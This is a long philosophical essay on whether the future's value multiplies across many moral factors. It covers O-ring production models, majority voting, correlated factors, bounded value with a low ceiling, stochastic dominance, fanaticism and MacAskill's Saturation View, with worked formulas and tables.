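These examples support the claim that a single flaw can greatly reduce value, but they don't show that flaws multiply. The suffering of farmed animals could cancel out human gains by subtraction. The essay's comparison with individual lives comes closer to multiplication. Someone with good health, friends and money who suffers from severe depression is only one problem away from an excellent life, yet their wellbeing may be nearer to the median than to the best. Wealth has a similar pattern. Its logarithm roughly follows a bell curve, as we would expect if wealth were the product of many independent advantages, and people who do well on all of them end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most.

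People may also underestimate how many factors there are. Someone who wants a promotion may think it would make life almost perfect, then get it and find that several other things are missing. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that a society that reached a great future would similarly find it had further to go than it had thought.

### When each factor is a share of agents

The toy model contains no agents, so by itself it doesn't determine how many of them must be right. The four ways of adding agents below are illustrations that don't come from the essay. They use the civilization of ten billion agents with equal resources and assume, as before, that the best feasible future is perfect.

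The most demanding natural option sets each factor equal to the share of agents who are right about that issue. If 80% of them have the correct view of digital beings, that factor is 0.8. When the same share x is right on each of N issues, total value is V = x^N, so x must be at least the Nth root of T for V to reach a threshold T.

| Number of issues | Share right on each issue for a mostly-great future | Share right on each issue for a near-best future |
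|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 87% | 98% |
| 10 | 93% | 99% |
| 20 | 97% | 99.5% |

With twenty issues, a near-best future allows only about 53 million of the ten billion agents to be wrong about each one. Doubling the number of issues roughly halves the share of agents who may be wrong about each, so the total number of errors allowed across the civilization hardly changes. That total averages about two-thirds of an error per agent for a mostly-great future and a tenth for a near-best one.

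These shares would be lower if we used the toy model's best feasible future as the benchmark instead of a perfect one. With five issues, a mostly-great future would then require 80% on each issue and a near-best future 90%. With ten, the figures would be 75% and 79%, because the best feasible future is much worse and so takes less agreement to match.

On this approach, an agent who is wrong about an issue reduces the value of everyone's resources. This assumption is reasonable for features of a civilization as a whole, such as equality between groups or the variety of its cultures, but harder to defend for the nature of wellbeing. If one agent fills a trillion star systems with machines that feel nothing, it is not obvious why the joy in another agent's trillion systems should be worth less.

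### When every agent is a factor

An even stricter rule would make each agent a factor in the value of the whole. A well-known economic model of production works like this within a single firm. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the rubber seals that malfunctioned in the cold and caused the space shuttle *Challenger*, with its thousands of other components, to explode.

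Kremer considers a firm whose product requires n tasks, with one worker for each. A worker's skill q is the fraction of the product's maximum value that we can expect to remain after that worker has done the task. A skill of 0.95 may describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or someone who always takes 5% off its value. The firm's expected output is

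E(y) = k^α × (q1 × q2 × … × qn) × n × B,

where k is the amount of capital, α determines how much extra capital adds, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made mistakes. A firm can't make up for low skill with more people, because two mediocre chefs don't equal one good one. Small differences in skill therefore become large differences in output. With twenty tasks, a firm whose workers all have a skill of 0.95 keeps 36% of the maximum value, while one whose workers have a skill of 0.90 keeps 12%.

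If the future were one such firm with ten billion workers, it would be mostly great only if each worker fell short of perfection by no more than about 7 parts in 100 billion. For a near-best future, the limit would be about 1 part in 100 billion. A single worker who achieved half of what was possible would halve the value of the future, and one who achieved nothing would reduce it to zero.

Nearly everyone would then have to be almost exactly right about ethics. But few people hold such a moral view. It implies that one agent who wastes a trillion star systems cancels all the good that 9,999,999,999 others do with theirs. Kremer's evidence consists of patterns in wages, firms and national incomes, so it gives no reason to accept this. Even in Kremer's economy, a mistake spoils only the product of the firm where it happens. Firms can copy the production process as often as they like, so the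 economy's output is a sum of many separate products.

Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds to Kremer's model a second kind of job, in which two mediocre workers do provide the same effective labour as one excellent worker. The additive formula treats resources in much the same way.

### When errors stay within an agent's share

If errors about ethics have only local effects, as mistakes do in Kremer's economy, we should multiply the factors within each agent's share and add up the results. If any error reduces the product to zero, an agent contributes its full share when it is right about every issue and nothing otherwise. The value of the future is then the combined share of the agents who are right about everything, which depends on how errors are distributed among all agents.

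Suppose 90% of agents are right on each issue.

| How errors are distributed | Value with 5 issues | Value with 10 issues |
|---|---|---|
| The same agents make all of them | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Each agent's errors are independent | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| No agent makes more than one | 0.50 | 0 |

If the same billion agents are wrong about everything, the other nine billion use their resources perfectly and the future is near-best. In general, V = x when the same agents make all the errors, so a mostly-great future needs 50% of agents to be right and a near-best one needs 90%, however many issues there are. A purely additive view requires the same shares if everyone else's resources go to waste.

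When errors are independent, the formula V = x^N applies again, with its stricter demands. The earlier population that split evenly on ten yes-or-no questions was an example, with one agent in 1,024 right about them all. The result is worse still when errors are spread as widely as possible. If a different billion agents are wrong about each of ten issues, every one of the civilization's ten billion agents makes exactly one mistake. The future is then worthless, even though nine out of ten agents are right about any given issue.

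Kremer's theory shows that a market can produce this kind of clustering. Suppose two workers with a skill of 0.9 and two with a skill of 0.5 form two pairs. If each skilled worker has a less skilled partner, the product of skills is 0.45 in each pair, for a total of 0.90. If workers pair up with their equals, the products are 0.81 and 0.25, for a total of 1.06. A firm that already has skilled workers gains the most from hiring another skilled worker, so it offers the highest wage, and workers of similar skill end up together.

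No comparable market matches correct views about population ethics with correct views about wellbeing. An agent who is right about one earns nothing extra by also being right about the other. Correct views would cluster in the same agents only if whatever makes people right about one issue also makes them right about others. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that a good enough way of reflecting is easier to achieve than a good enough set of values, because a somewhat mistaken method may correct itself and arrive at the right view, while somewhat mistaken values tend to preserve themselves. If so, agents who reflect well might get most issues right and the rest might get most of them wrong. But agents with good methods could still make scattered errors on the hardest questions, and because the factors multiply, those errors would be enough to destroy most of the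 value of their shares.

### When a vote settles each issue for everyone

A civilization might decide some issues collectively, with one law on the rights of digital beings, for instance, and one rule for dividing up space. If a majority vote settles every issue and everybody complies, only a bare majority of five billion and one agents needs to be right about each. Each factor is then 1 instead of 0.5000000001, and the future is perfect even though almost half the population disagrees with each decision.

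The majority can consist of different people on each issue. Suppose three agents vote on three issues, and each is wrong about a different one. Every vote goes the right way by two to one, although nobody is right about everything. If each agent instead acted alone with its own share of the resources, each would get one issue wrong in its share, and the future would be worthless.

Voting also introduces a sharp threshold that the additive formula doesn't have. If five billion and one agents are wrong about one issue, its factor falls to zero, and so does the value of the whole future. In a population this large, voters who each had a 51% chance of being right would be virtually certain to reach the right decision if their errors were independent. But people who share a culture, a teacher or an interest tend to make the same mistakes, and then having many voters protects much less against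 a wrong decision.

The bare-majority rule also depends on each issue having only two answers. If four theories of population ethics compete and the most popular one wins, the right theory could win with 26% support or lose with 49%. Forethought criticises plurality voting because it records only one choice from each voter and gives little incentive to choose honestly. Approval voting, which lets people endorse as many options as they like, does better, but major institutions have rarely adopted such reforms. The outcome also depends on whether people vote for what they think is right, what benefits them, or what they expect others to approve of.

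Someone must also decide who can vote. If digital beings can vote and soon outnumber everyone else, most of them need to be right. Some issues would probably never come to a vote, such as exactly which experiences an agent creates in its own galaxies. A civilization could therefore decide by majority vote how to treat digital beings and still depend on each agent's judgement about wellbeing.

### When factors rise and fall together

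The toy model treats the factors as independent, but a society that is careful about one moral issue will probably be careful about others. Forethought points out that this correlation would greatly raise the average value of the future, even if the average score on each factor stayed the same.

Suppose a civilization faces five yes-or-no questions, has an even chance of getting each right, and loses everything if it gets any wrong. If the answers are independent, it has one chance in 32 of a perfect future. If it always gets either all of them right or all of them wrong, it has one chance in two. The chance of getting each question right is the same in both cases, but in the second, a right answer never occurs alongside a wrong one that ruins the future.

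In the toy model, complete correlation means that all N factors have the same score u, so the value of the future is u^N. If u is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the average of u^N is 1/(N + 1). With five factors, the average value is 1/32 when the factors are independent and 1/6 when they are completely correlated, more than five times as much. With ten, it rises from 1/1,024 to 1/11.

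| Five-factor model | Independent factors | Identical factors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value | 0.031 | 0.167 |
| Median value | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| Best feasible future | 0.64 | 0.9995 |
| Chance of a mostly-great future | 0.6% | 13% |
| Chance of a near-best future | 0.03% | 2% |

Correlation also raises the value of the best feasible future, so the average future rises only from 5% to 17% of that value. The chance of a mostly-great future still increases about twentyfold.

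When each factor is the share of agents who are right about an issue, correlation between the factors doesn't lower the share a civilization needs. With five issues, it must still reach 87% on each for a mostly-great future, but a civilization that reaches 87% on one is more likely to reach it on the others. The required share does fall if errors cluster in the same agents and have only local effects.

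Forethought concludes that efforts that improve many factors at once are especially valuable. Suppose five independent factors each have an average score of 0.5. Raising one average to 0.75 adds 0.016 to the expected value of the future, while raising all five adds 0.206, which is thirteen times the gain from five times the improvement. Spreading out a fixed total improvement helps much less. Raising one average by 0.25 gives an expected value of 0.047, and raising all five by 0.05 gives 0.050. Most of the benefit therefore comes from finding something that improves every factor, such as better methods of reflection or more trustworthy advice from AI systems. The essay also presents correlation as an argument for leaving the decisions to a single decision-maker.

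### Are very fragile futures worth trying to improve?

If value is a product of many factors, the typical future looks poor compared with the best possible one, which seems to leave plenty of room for improvement. In a comment on the forum summary, Carl Shulman objected that the same reasoning implies we can achieve little of that improvement. If we are likely to get many factors wrong, we will still get many wrong after fixing the few we can influence. We might raise the value of the future tenfold, but only from 10^−10 to 10^−9 of the best possible.

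That improvement adds less than a billionth of the best possible value. Suppose instead that a civilization would naturally reach the best future, perhaps because wealth, better knowledge and better bargaining led it to get things right systematically. Reducing the chance of losing that future by one in a million would then add over a thousand times as much value. Shulman therefore thought that preventing catastrophes that would disrupt this success, such as a permanent and capricious dictatorship, was more worthwhile than working on cases where value is extremely fragile.

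MacAskill replied that the objection depends on the number of factors. It may hold for a hundred but not for five, so the best opportunities may be in cases where value is the product of only a few factors. With five factors each at 0.5, perfecting one raises the value of the future from 0.031 to 0.063, where 1 is the best possible. With a hundred factors each at 0.5, perfecting fifty of them would still leave the future with about one part in a quadrillion of the best possible value.

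MacAskill also proposed working on cases where society has got every factor right but one, or improving all the factors together. If four of the five factors are perfect and the last is at 0.5, fixing it adds half of all achievable value. Moorhouse added that Shulman's preferred strategy of protecting a civilization that is on course for success could make the factors more correlated.

The reply works for five factors, but the essay lists more. With thirteen factors at 0.5, perfecting one adds only 0.00012. Getting more people to be right about ethics also adds little when there are many factors. Suppose each factor equals the share of agents who are right about one issue, and campaigners raise that share from 50% to 55% on each of a hundred issues. The value of the future increases nearly 14,000-fold but is still only about 10^−26. For a mostly-great future, the share would have to be 99.3%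 on every issue.

MacAskill accepted Shulman's comparison if success is likely because future people will find the right moral view and act on it. But he thought the comparison fails if success is likely because the correct view is an easygoing one. The comparison sets the value of the best future at 1 on every moral theory, which is only a convention of notation, and far more may be at stake on one theory than on another.

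### What would justify multiplying?

Many people will agree that a happy civilization without freedom falls far short of the best. This does not show that happiness and freedom multiply, because a sum that gave freedom a large weight would have the same implication. Ranking futures that are certain to happen cannot settle the matter either. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so as long as no score is zero, multiplying the scores puts these futures in the same order as adding their logarithms.

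The two rules differ over gambles, which are also the basis of the scale on which a best feasible future is worth 1. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, distinguishes two conditions. A factor is *preferentially independent* of the others if their levels never affect how we rank guaranteed outcomes that differ only in that factor. It is *utility independent* if their levels never affect how we rank gambles over it. Utility independence is the stronger condition, because a guaranteed outcome is a gamble with one possible result.

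Keeney and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa worked out what these conditions imply in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, which Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, summarises for engineering students. If two factors y and z are each utility independent of the other, the value of any combination is

u(y, z) = a·u(y) + b·u(z) + c·u(y)·u(z),

where u(y) and u(z) score each factor from 0 to 1, and a, b and c add up to 1. If c is zero, value is a sum. Otherwise, adding a constant and changing the units turns the formula into a product.

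A choice between two coin tosses shows the sign of c. The first toss gives a civilization either both happiness and freedom or neither, and the second gives it only one of the two. Each offers a 50% chance of happiness and a 50% chance of freedom, so someone for whom value is a sum will be indifferent. Someone who prefers the first toss treats happiness and freedom as complements, so c is positive. It is negative for someone who prefers the second, because they treat the two as substitutes, with either one making up for much of the lack of the other.

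Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) extends the result to any number of factors, using only as many assumptions as there are factors. Each assumption concerns either a trade-off between two factors or gambles over one, so a person can check them one at a time. Keeney applied the method to a six-factor decision about developing Mexico City's airport. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't test their moral factors this way, and they present the product only as a toy model.

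Even passing the test would not be enough for that model, because in the formula above, a future with perfect happiness and no freedom still has a value of a. Complete failure on either factor destroys all value only if a and b are both zero. In *The Zero-Condition*, Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues (1998) use two conditions to identify when this happens. First, a factor must have a zero level, at which the levels of all the others stop mattering. Second, if a gamble over one factor is exactly as good as some certain level of it, this must stay true whatever the levels of the other factors, as long as none is at zero. They prove that if every factor but one has a zero level, value is a pure product exactly when the second condition holds for those factors.

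The main example of factors that multiply is the length and quality of life. If someone has zero years left to live, it makes no difference whether those years would be healthy, so length has a natural zero. Preferences over coin tosses show that length and quality don't just add up. Most of us would rather have an even chance of 25 years in excellent health or one year in poor health than an even chance of 25 years in poor health or one year in excellent health. But even here, multiplication is not always right. One patient, whose condition was almost intolerable, wanted to live at least five more years to see his son graduate. For someone like him, more life might be good until a certain date and bad afterwards, which no product of length and quality can represent.

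Some of the proposed moral factors have a natural zero, at which other factors stop mattering. If there are no beings, their wellbeing makes no difference. If only conscious experience matters and nobody is conscious, scale makes no difference. Diversity and equality are less plausible examples. Anyone who thinks it would be better for a civilization of identical clones to be happy than miserable rejects the zero-condition for diversity, and with it the idea that a total lack of diversity makes a future worthless.

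Scores that run only from 0 to 1 also cannot represent futures worse than extinction. If we allow negative scores, we need to be careful about which factors can have them, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one. Fishburn and Keeney's *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (1975) considers value with no upper or lower limit. Under its independence assumptions, either value is a sum or some preferences about one factor must reverse depending on the other factors. Total utilitarianism has such a reversal, because a larger population is better when average wellbeing is positive and worse when it is negative.

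The standard theorem also assumes that every combination of scores is possible, but many combinations of scores on moral factors are not. For example, a civilization with no inhabitants can't be diverse. *Decomposition of utility functions on subsets of product sets* proves that two more conditions are necessary when some combinations are impossible.

If total failure on an issue leaves part of the future's value intact, fewer people need to be right. Suppose that such a failure halves the value. Each factor is then 0.5 + 0.5x, where x is the share of agents who are right about that issue. With five issues, a mostly-great future requires 74% of agents to be right on each issue instead of 87%, but a near-best one still requires 96% instead of 98%.

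## When value has a low ceiling

On the additive and multiplicative views above, one well-used star system provides almost none of the value possible when 10^22 are within reach. A bounded view puts a ceiling on how good a future can be. If that ceiling is low enough, the same star system might provide half of the value possible. Some bounded views are so easygoing that a near-best future needs only one agent in ten billion to be right about ethics.

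### How little has to go right

As an illustration, let g be the number of star systems devoted to good things and b the number devoted to bad ones, measured so that one unit of g is a common-sense utopia and one unit of b exactly cancels it. Suppose that each further star system of net good closes half of the remaining distance to the ceiling. Then

V = 1 − 2^−(g−b).

This is an example of *joint aggregation*, which means subtracting bads from goods and then applying the ceiling to the difference. Applying the ceiling to goods and bads separately gives very different results. The formula covers only futures in which the goods at least match the bads.

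One common-sense utopia is worth 0.5 and two are worth 0.75. A future is near-best only if 2^−(g−b) is at most 0.1, so goods (g) must exceed bads (b) by at least log2(10), or about 3.3 star systems out of 10^22. Each agent in the illustrative civilization controls a trillion star systems, so if everyone else's use of resources is neutral, a single agent can produce a near-best future using about three trillionths of its resources.

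That agent doesn't have to be precise either. If each of its star systems were only a billionth as good as a common-sense utopia, a trillion of them would still add up to a thousand utopias, and V would be indistinguishable from 1. The agent may not even need moral beliefs, since people who settled four star systems just to live pleasantly among friends would bring V to 0.94.

Harm makes the requirement stricter, because goods must still outweigh bads overall. Suppose a share s of resources goes to common-sense utopias and everyone else does an average of h units of harm per star system. Goods exceed bads when s > (1 − s)h, or equivalently when s > h/(1 + h). The additional 3.3 star systems are too few to affect the percentages.

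| Average harm per star system held by everyone else (h) | Share that must do good | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 star systems | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 10 million |
| 0.01 | 1% | 99 million |
| 0.1 | 9% | 909 million |
| 1 | just over 50% | just over 5 billion |
| 10 | 91% | 9.1 billion |

When value has a low ceiling, the same shares are enough for a mostly-great future and a near-best one. If everyone else does as much harm as the best use does good, a bare majority is enough for both, whereas a linear view requires 75% for a mostly-great future and 95% for a near-best one. Broad decency is therefore enough even if almost nobody knows what the best future would be, as long as decency means that most people do little harm and that the good things people make outweigh the bad ones.

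### How low the ceiling must be

These results depend on the ceiling being extremely low compared with what the reachable universe could support. To see how they change as the ceiling rises, let K be the number of star systems of net good that would take a future halfway to the ceiling, so that value is 1 − 2^(−(g−b)/K). As before, a best feasible future uses everything perfectly, and everyone else is neutral.

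| Star systems needed to get halfway (K) | Share needed for a mostly-great future | Share needed for a near-best future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one star system | 3.3 star systems |
| 10^12 | one agent | four agents |
| 10^20 | 1% | 3.3% |
| 10^21 | 10% | 33% |
| 10^22 | 42% | 86% |
| 10^23 | 49% | 90% |

By the last row, the view is effectively linear, because even a perfect civilization would get only 7% of the way to the ceiling, and the curve is still almost straight at that point.

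In the middle rows, such as the one where K is 10^20, a small minority can produce a near-best future, but a single common-sense utopia is worth less than one part in 10^20. Such a view doesn't support the intuition that common-sense utopia is already a great future. That intuition is one of the main reasons for having a ceiling at all, so Forethought finds higher ceilings poorly motivated.

### A ceiling on the whole universe

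The most natural bounded view puts an upper limit on the total value of everything that exists, including what lies beyond our reach. Forethought argues that such a view is linear in practice. The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilizations, so humanity can change the total value only slightly, and over such a small range a smooth curve is almost a straight line.

Good things beyond our reach can greatly increase the share of resources that a near-best future requires, even when value has a low ceiling. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) report in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that the universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we could ever reach. If x star systems of good are worth x/(x + 1) and nothing else exists, one star system gets halfway to the ceiling and nine get 90% of the way. But if the rest of the universe is as full of good things as humanity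 could make its own part, a mostly-great future requires 49.8% of the resources within reach and a near-best one requires 89.9%, almost the same as on a linear view.

But the argument doesn't work for every curve. On the exponential curve used earlier, a background of Z star systems of good multiplies the value of everything humanity can add by 2^−Z. The values of the best feasible future and common-sense utopia shrink by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change and the view stays easygoing. The view also becomes very strange, because someone who held it and didn't know how many aliens exist would care almost exclusively about the possibility that there are hardly any, since humanity's future would have negligible value otherwise.

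Tarsney and Thomas prove related results for views that don't simply add up wellbeing. Average utilitarianism, for example, values a world by the average wellbeing of everyone in it. If n people with wellbeing w join a background population of size Z whose average is c, the average rises by n(w − c)/(Z + n). When Z is much larger than n, this is nearly n(w − c)/Z, which is proportional to n. They prove similar results for many egalitarian views and for variable-value views, on which extra people add less and less value. Their theorems don't cover a ceiling on total wellbeing, but they show the same tendency for value to become nearly additive when the background population is large.

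Tarsney and Thomas also give a numerical example. A current generation of 10^10 people with an average wellbeing of 1 can sacrifice some of that wellbeing to reduce a 50% risk of losing a future population of 10^17 people with an average wellbeing of 2. If nobody else has ever existed, average utilitarianism justifies giving up only two billionths of a unit of average wellbeing to cut the risk by one in a billion. With a background population of 10^20 beings whose average wellbeing is zero, it justifies giving up 0.02 units, which is ten million times as much and almost exactly what an additive view would justify. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 5 × 10^20 vertebrates have lived on Earth over the past 500 million years, so the background population could be that large even without aliens.

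One response is to count only what lies in our causal future, the region we can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that it is hard to see why improving this region should count in favour of an act that makes the world as a whole worse. The restriction can also bring people with identical values into conflict. In their example, one average utilitarian chooses first and creates a miserable person who will still be alive when a second chooses. Because the miserable person would lower the average in the second chooser's future, the second chooser creates three happy people instead of one slightly happier person, to dilute the misery. Both choosers would have preferred the three happy people without the miserable one.

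### A ceiling on humanity's contribution

An easygoing view therefore usually needs a ceiling on the difference that humanity makes, whatever else exists. Forethought objects that such views violate *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of goodness, and more likely to reach some level.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a fair coin. Each number in the table is the total goodness of the world, and x is any positive amount.

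| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

Suppose the world will be worth 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 either way, so the world ends up worth 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and x on tails, where x is more than 20, so the world ends up worth 10 or x. For anyone who cares only about how good the world is, B must be better. But if each unit is one common-sense utopia and we apply the low-ceiling formula to the amount added, A has an expected value of 0.999 and B has at most 0.5, however large x is.

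Greaves and colleagues discuss philanthropists who dislike the risk of making no difference themselves. They conclude that such preferences can't express pure benevolence, but don't call them morally inappropriate. They also show that people with these preferences can frustrate one another's aims. In one example, two people each choose between saving two lives for certain while causing a small harm, and a gamble that saves either four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one would succeed. Both people choose the certain option, so together they save four lives and cause two small harms. If both had gambled, they would have saved four lives and caused no harm.

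This second problem would be severe if each of the ten billion agents in the example civilization had a separate ceiling. A single ceiling on humanity's combined contribution avoids the problem within the civilization but still conflicts with stochastic dominance. Defenders can say that humanity is responsible only for its own part of the universe. That may be a reasonable principle about responsibility, but it doesn't explain why choosing A would make the world better.

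### Balanced futures and extinction

Joint aggregation causes a further problem, which Forethought calls *scale tipping*. A future might contain a million galaxies of misery and just enough galaxies of happiness to cancel it out. On a low-ceiling view with joint aggregation, this future is exactly as good as extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make it mostly great.

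The same thing can happen in the illustrative civilization. Suppose that half of all star systems contain common-sense utopias and the other half contain an equal and opposite amount of misery, so V is 0. Converting two star systems from misery to utopia raises g − b to 4 and V to 0.94. On a linear view, the balanced future is also only as good as extinction, but the conversion adds just 4 × 10^−22. It seems implausible that two star systems out of 10^22 could make almost the whole difference between extinction and a near-best future. A higher ceiling would make the change more gradual, but it would also make common-sense utopia less valuable.

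The view must also specify how to value futures in which bads outweigh goods. If value has no lower limit, or only a very distant one, a small risk of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the best feasible future is worth 1, and the worst is worth −10,000, Forethought's illustrative figure. Extinction is then better than a gamble between the best and worst futures if the worst has more than about a 0.01% chance. On a linear view where the worst future is as bad as the best is good, that chance would have to exceed 50%.

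So a view on which almost any decent civilization is near-best may also imply that having no civilization at all would be better. This only ranks outcomes, so it doesn't mean anyone ought to bring about extinction. Forethought notes that the conclusion might not follow if aliens would settle our part of the cosmos in our absence and were even more likely than we are to fill it with misery.

A lower limit of −1 would remove the preference for extinction in such cases, but it would create a different problem. If bads already exceed goods by ten star systems, the future is worth −0.999 and can hardly get worse. A coin toss between filling the rest of the universe with misery and creating enough good to offset the bads would be an improvement, with an expected value of −0.5.

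### Why people want a ceiling

The case for easygoing views starts with the intuition that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is better than a long shot at something greater. On the low-ceiling formula, no gamble with less than a 50% chance of success can be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Linear views, by contrast, favour the long shot if the prize is big enough.

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on joint work with Tarsney, calls the general problem *fanaticism*. A view is fanatical if it implies that, for any guaranteed good outcome and any probability, however small, that probability of a good enough prize, with nothing otherwise, is better than the guarantee. Even more disturbingly, total utilitarianism combined with standard decision theory implies that a billion galaxies of bliss for certain would be worse than a gamble with a 99.99999%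 chance of a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering and a 0.00001% chance of a good enough outcome.

A ceiling on value prevents fanaticism, because a small probability of even the best outcome has only a small expected value. But there is an argument for fanaticism in which each step looks sensible. Someone with a guaranteed good outcome exchanges it for a 99.9% chance of ten times as much wellbeing. Each further exchange multiplies the wellbeing by ten again and the chance of success by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10^22.

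Under the low-ceiling formula, someone who starts with one common-sense utopia should accept the first exchange, which raises expected value from 0.5 to 0.998, and refuse the second, which lowers it slightly. Refusing avoids fanaticism, but critics can reasonably ask why a hundred utopias should be barely better than ten. A ceiling would be more satisfying with an explanation of why extra good things stop adding much value.

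### The Saturation View

MacAskill's explanation is that a future can run out of new kinds of good things. The draft compares two worlds with equally large populations. In one, everyone has an excellent life and no two lives are much alike. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the happiest person in the first. Total wellbeing, average wellbeing and equality are all higher in the world of copies, so most theories of population ethics rank it higher, but MacAskill thinks the varied world is better.

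The *Saturation View* represents possible experiences as points on a landscape, where similar experiences lie close together. An experience adds to the amount of good at its own point and at points nearby, in proportion to how much wellbeing it contains. Each further near-duplicate adds less value, and each region has a maximum. If we divide the landscape into regions s, the value of a world is

V = Σ C(s)·φ(I⁺(s)) − Σ C(s)·φ(I⁻(s)).

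I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the total positive and negative wellbeing in or near region s, and φ is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1 and gradually flattens. C(s) is the most value region s can contribute. The sum of C(s) over all regions is finite, so total value has a ceiling.

The draft's toy version has a landscape of nine cells in a square, each of which can contribute up to 1. Any experience with more than a trace of wellbeing also contributes to the neighbouring cells. Even infinitely many copies of one experience can affect at most six cells, so a world of copies is worth less than 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

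MacAskill's preferred version differs from the toy version in two ways. First, each experience affects only a tiny part of the landscape, so approaching the ceiling would probably take trillions of trillions of different kinds of experience. Second, φ is nearly linear until a region contains very many similar experiences. One curve in the draft is still linear to within one part in 10,000 when a region is halfway to its maximum. The second copy of a blissful life is therefore worth almost as much as the first, and in ordinary circumstances the view gives nearly the same results as total utilitarianism.

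This gives a reason to stop at some point in the series of exchanges. Tenfold gains in wellbeing are worth taking while there are new kinds of experience to create, but eventually the only way to achieve them is to add more of what already exists in abundance.

### Do fewer people have to agree on the Saturation View?

The draft doesn't calculate how many agents must be right, so the following is an inference from a simplified model. The model divides the landscape into 1,000 equal regions and assumes that value rises linearly with resources in each region until that region is full. F is the fraction of all reachable resources needed to fill every region.

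Disagreement does much less harm when value depends on variety. Suppose a thousand groups each hold 0.1% of resources, and each is convinced that a different kind of life is best and creates only that. If the groups' ideals fall in different regions and F is at most 1, every region is full and the future is perfect, although no two groups agree. On a linear view where only one of these ideals has any value, the same civilization achieves 0.1% of the possible value. If all ten billion agents instead agreed on the single best experience and produced only that, the future might be perfect on the linear view but would be worth 0.001 on this model.

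The share of resources that agents must put to good use depends on F. If F is 1%, agents who spread their efforts well need only 0.5% of resources (50 million agents) for a mostly-great future and 0.9% (90 million agents) for a near-best one. If F is 100% or more, they need 50% and 90%, the same as on a linear view. Nobody knows what F is, but both features of MacAskill's preferred version push it upwards. The Saturation View has a ceiling, but there is no reason to think the ceiling is low.

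In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill says the view implies that a near-best future is a very narrow target. Even a future full of joyful and diverse lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if those lives were all broadly human, with no good alien or artificial lives among them. If human-like lives cover 5% of the landscape, for example, people who create only such lives can't raise the value above 0.05, however many of them there are. When F is 1%, another 85 million agents would have to fill most of the remaining regions. These agents could have different ideals, but they would have to want lives very unlike their own to exist.

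MacAskill doubts that this would happen without coordination. If everyone seeks the best life for themselves, they may all arrive at the same few kinds. People who value variety might prefer that different groups live very differently, but each would gain little by being the only one to change. So the Saturation View probably requires fewer people to share one ideal than a linear view does, but a civilization would still need enough people who recognise the value of variety and act on it.

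The ceiling also applies to the whole universe, so aliens may already have filled some regions. One of MacAskill's readers suggested that an infinite universe probably contains every possible kind of experience infinitely many times, so nothing we do could add value. The draft accepts that we may live in such a world. MacAskill leans towards a version of the view in which one more good life in a full region still adds an infinitesimal amount of value, which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. We could then still rank our options, but no choice that only adds good lives could bring such a world measurably closer to its ceiling.

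### Objections to valuing variety

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that nobody benefits from variety across lives, because moving from the world of copies to the varied one must make some people's lives worse and need not make anyone's better. MacAskill replies that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not benefits to individuals. He adds that most of us would choose a long life of varied joys over endless repetition of our single best moment, even though some moments would then be worse than they could have been.

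The analogy depends on the claim that what is good within one life is also good across many. A person who lives a varied life can remember and appreciate the variety, but people who never meet can't. A commenter on *The Saturation View*, a forum post that summarises the draft, argued that the intuition counts the same benefit twice, because we imagine being bored in the world of copies even though the stated levels of wellbeing already account for any boredom. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that each person's wellbeing would matter for its contribution to a diverse collection rather than for that person's sake.

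On this view, one more tortured being makes the world hardly any worse if the landscape is already full of similar suffering. MacAskill calls this the problem of "cheap suffering" and considers it the strongest argument against the view. Setting the lower limit on value extremely low would confine the problem to extraordinary cases. But the forum commenter who raised this objection replied that other theories also face their best-known problems only in enormous populations, so it would be inconsistent to excuse this theory on those grounds.

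Critics also questioned whether the landscape is more than a device for getting the desired answers. The *Repugnant Conclusion* is that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any population of excellent ones. The view avoids it by assuming that barely good experiences can cover only a limited part of the landscape. Another forum commenter called this an ad hoc patch and thought that mediocre lives might be just as diverse as excellent ones. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* similarly criticises the draft for fitting its map of experiences to its authors' moral intuitions. MacAskill acknowledges this and offers some independent support, such as the idea that creative insight can't be barely pleasant. But this fitting means we can't yet use the view to work out how large the landscape is, and the number of people who must be right depends on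 its size.

### Uncertainty about the ceiling

Someone who is unsure whether value has a ceiling needs a way to combine different views. Forethought considers a person who gives equal credence to three of them. In this example, common-sense utopia has a value of 0.0001 on the unbounded view, where 0.0001 stands for any very small number.

| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
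|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Bounded above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bounded above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The simplest method is to average each column. Common-sense utopia then scores (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533, so it counts as mostly great even though it is nearly worthless on one of the three views.

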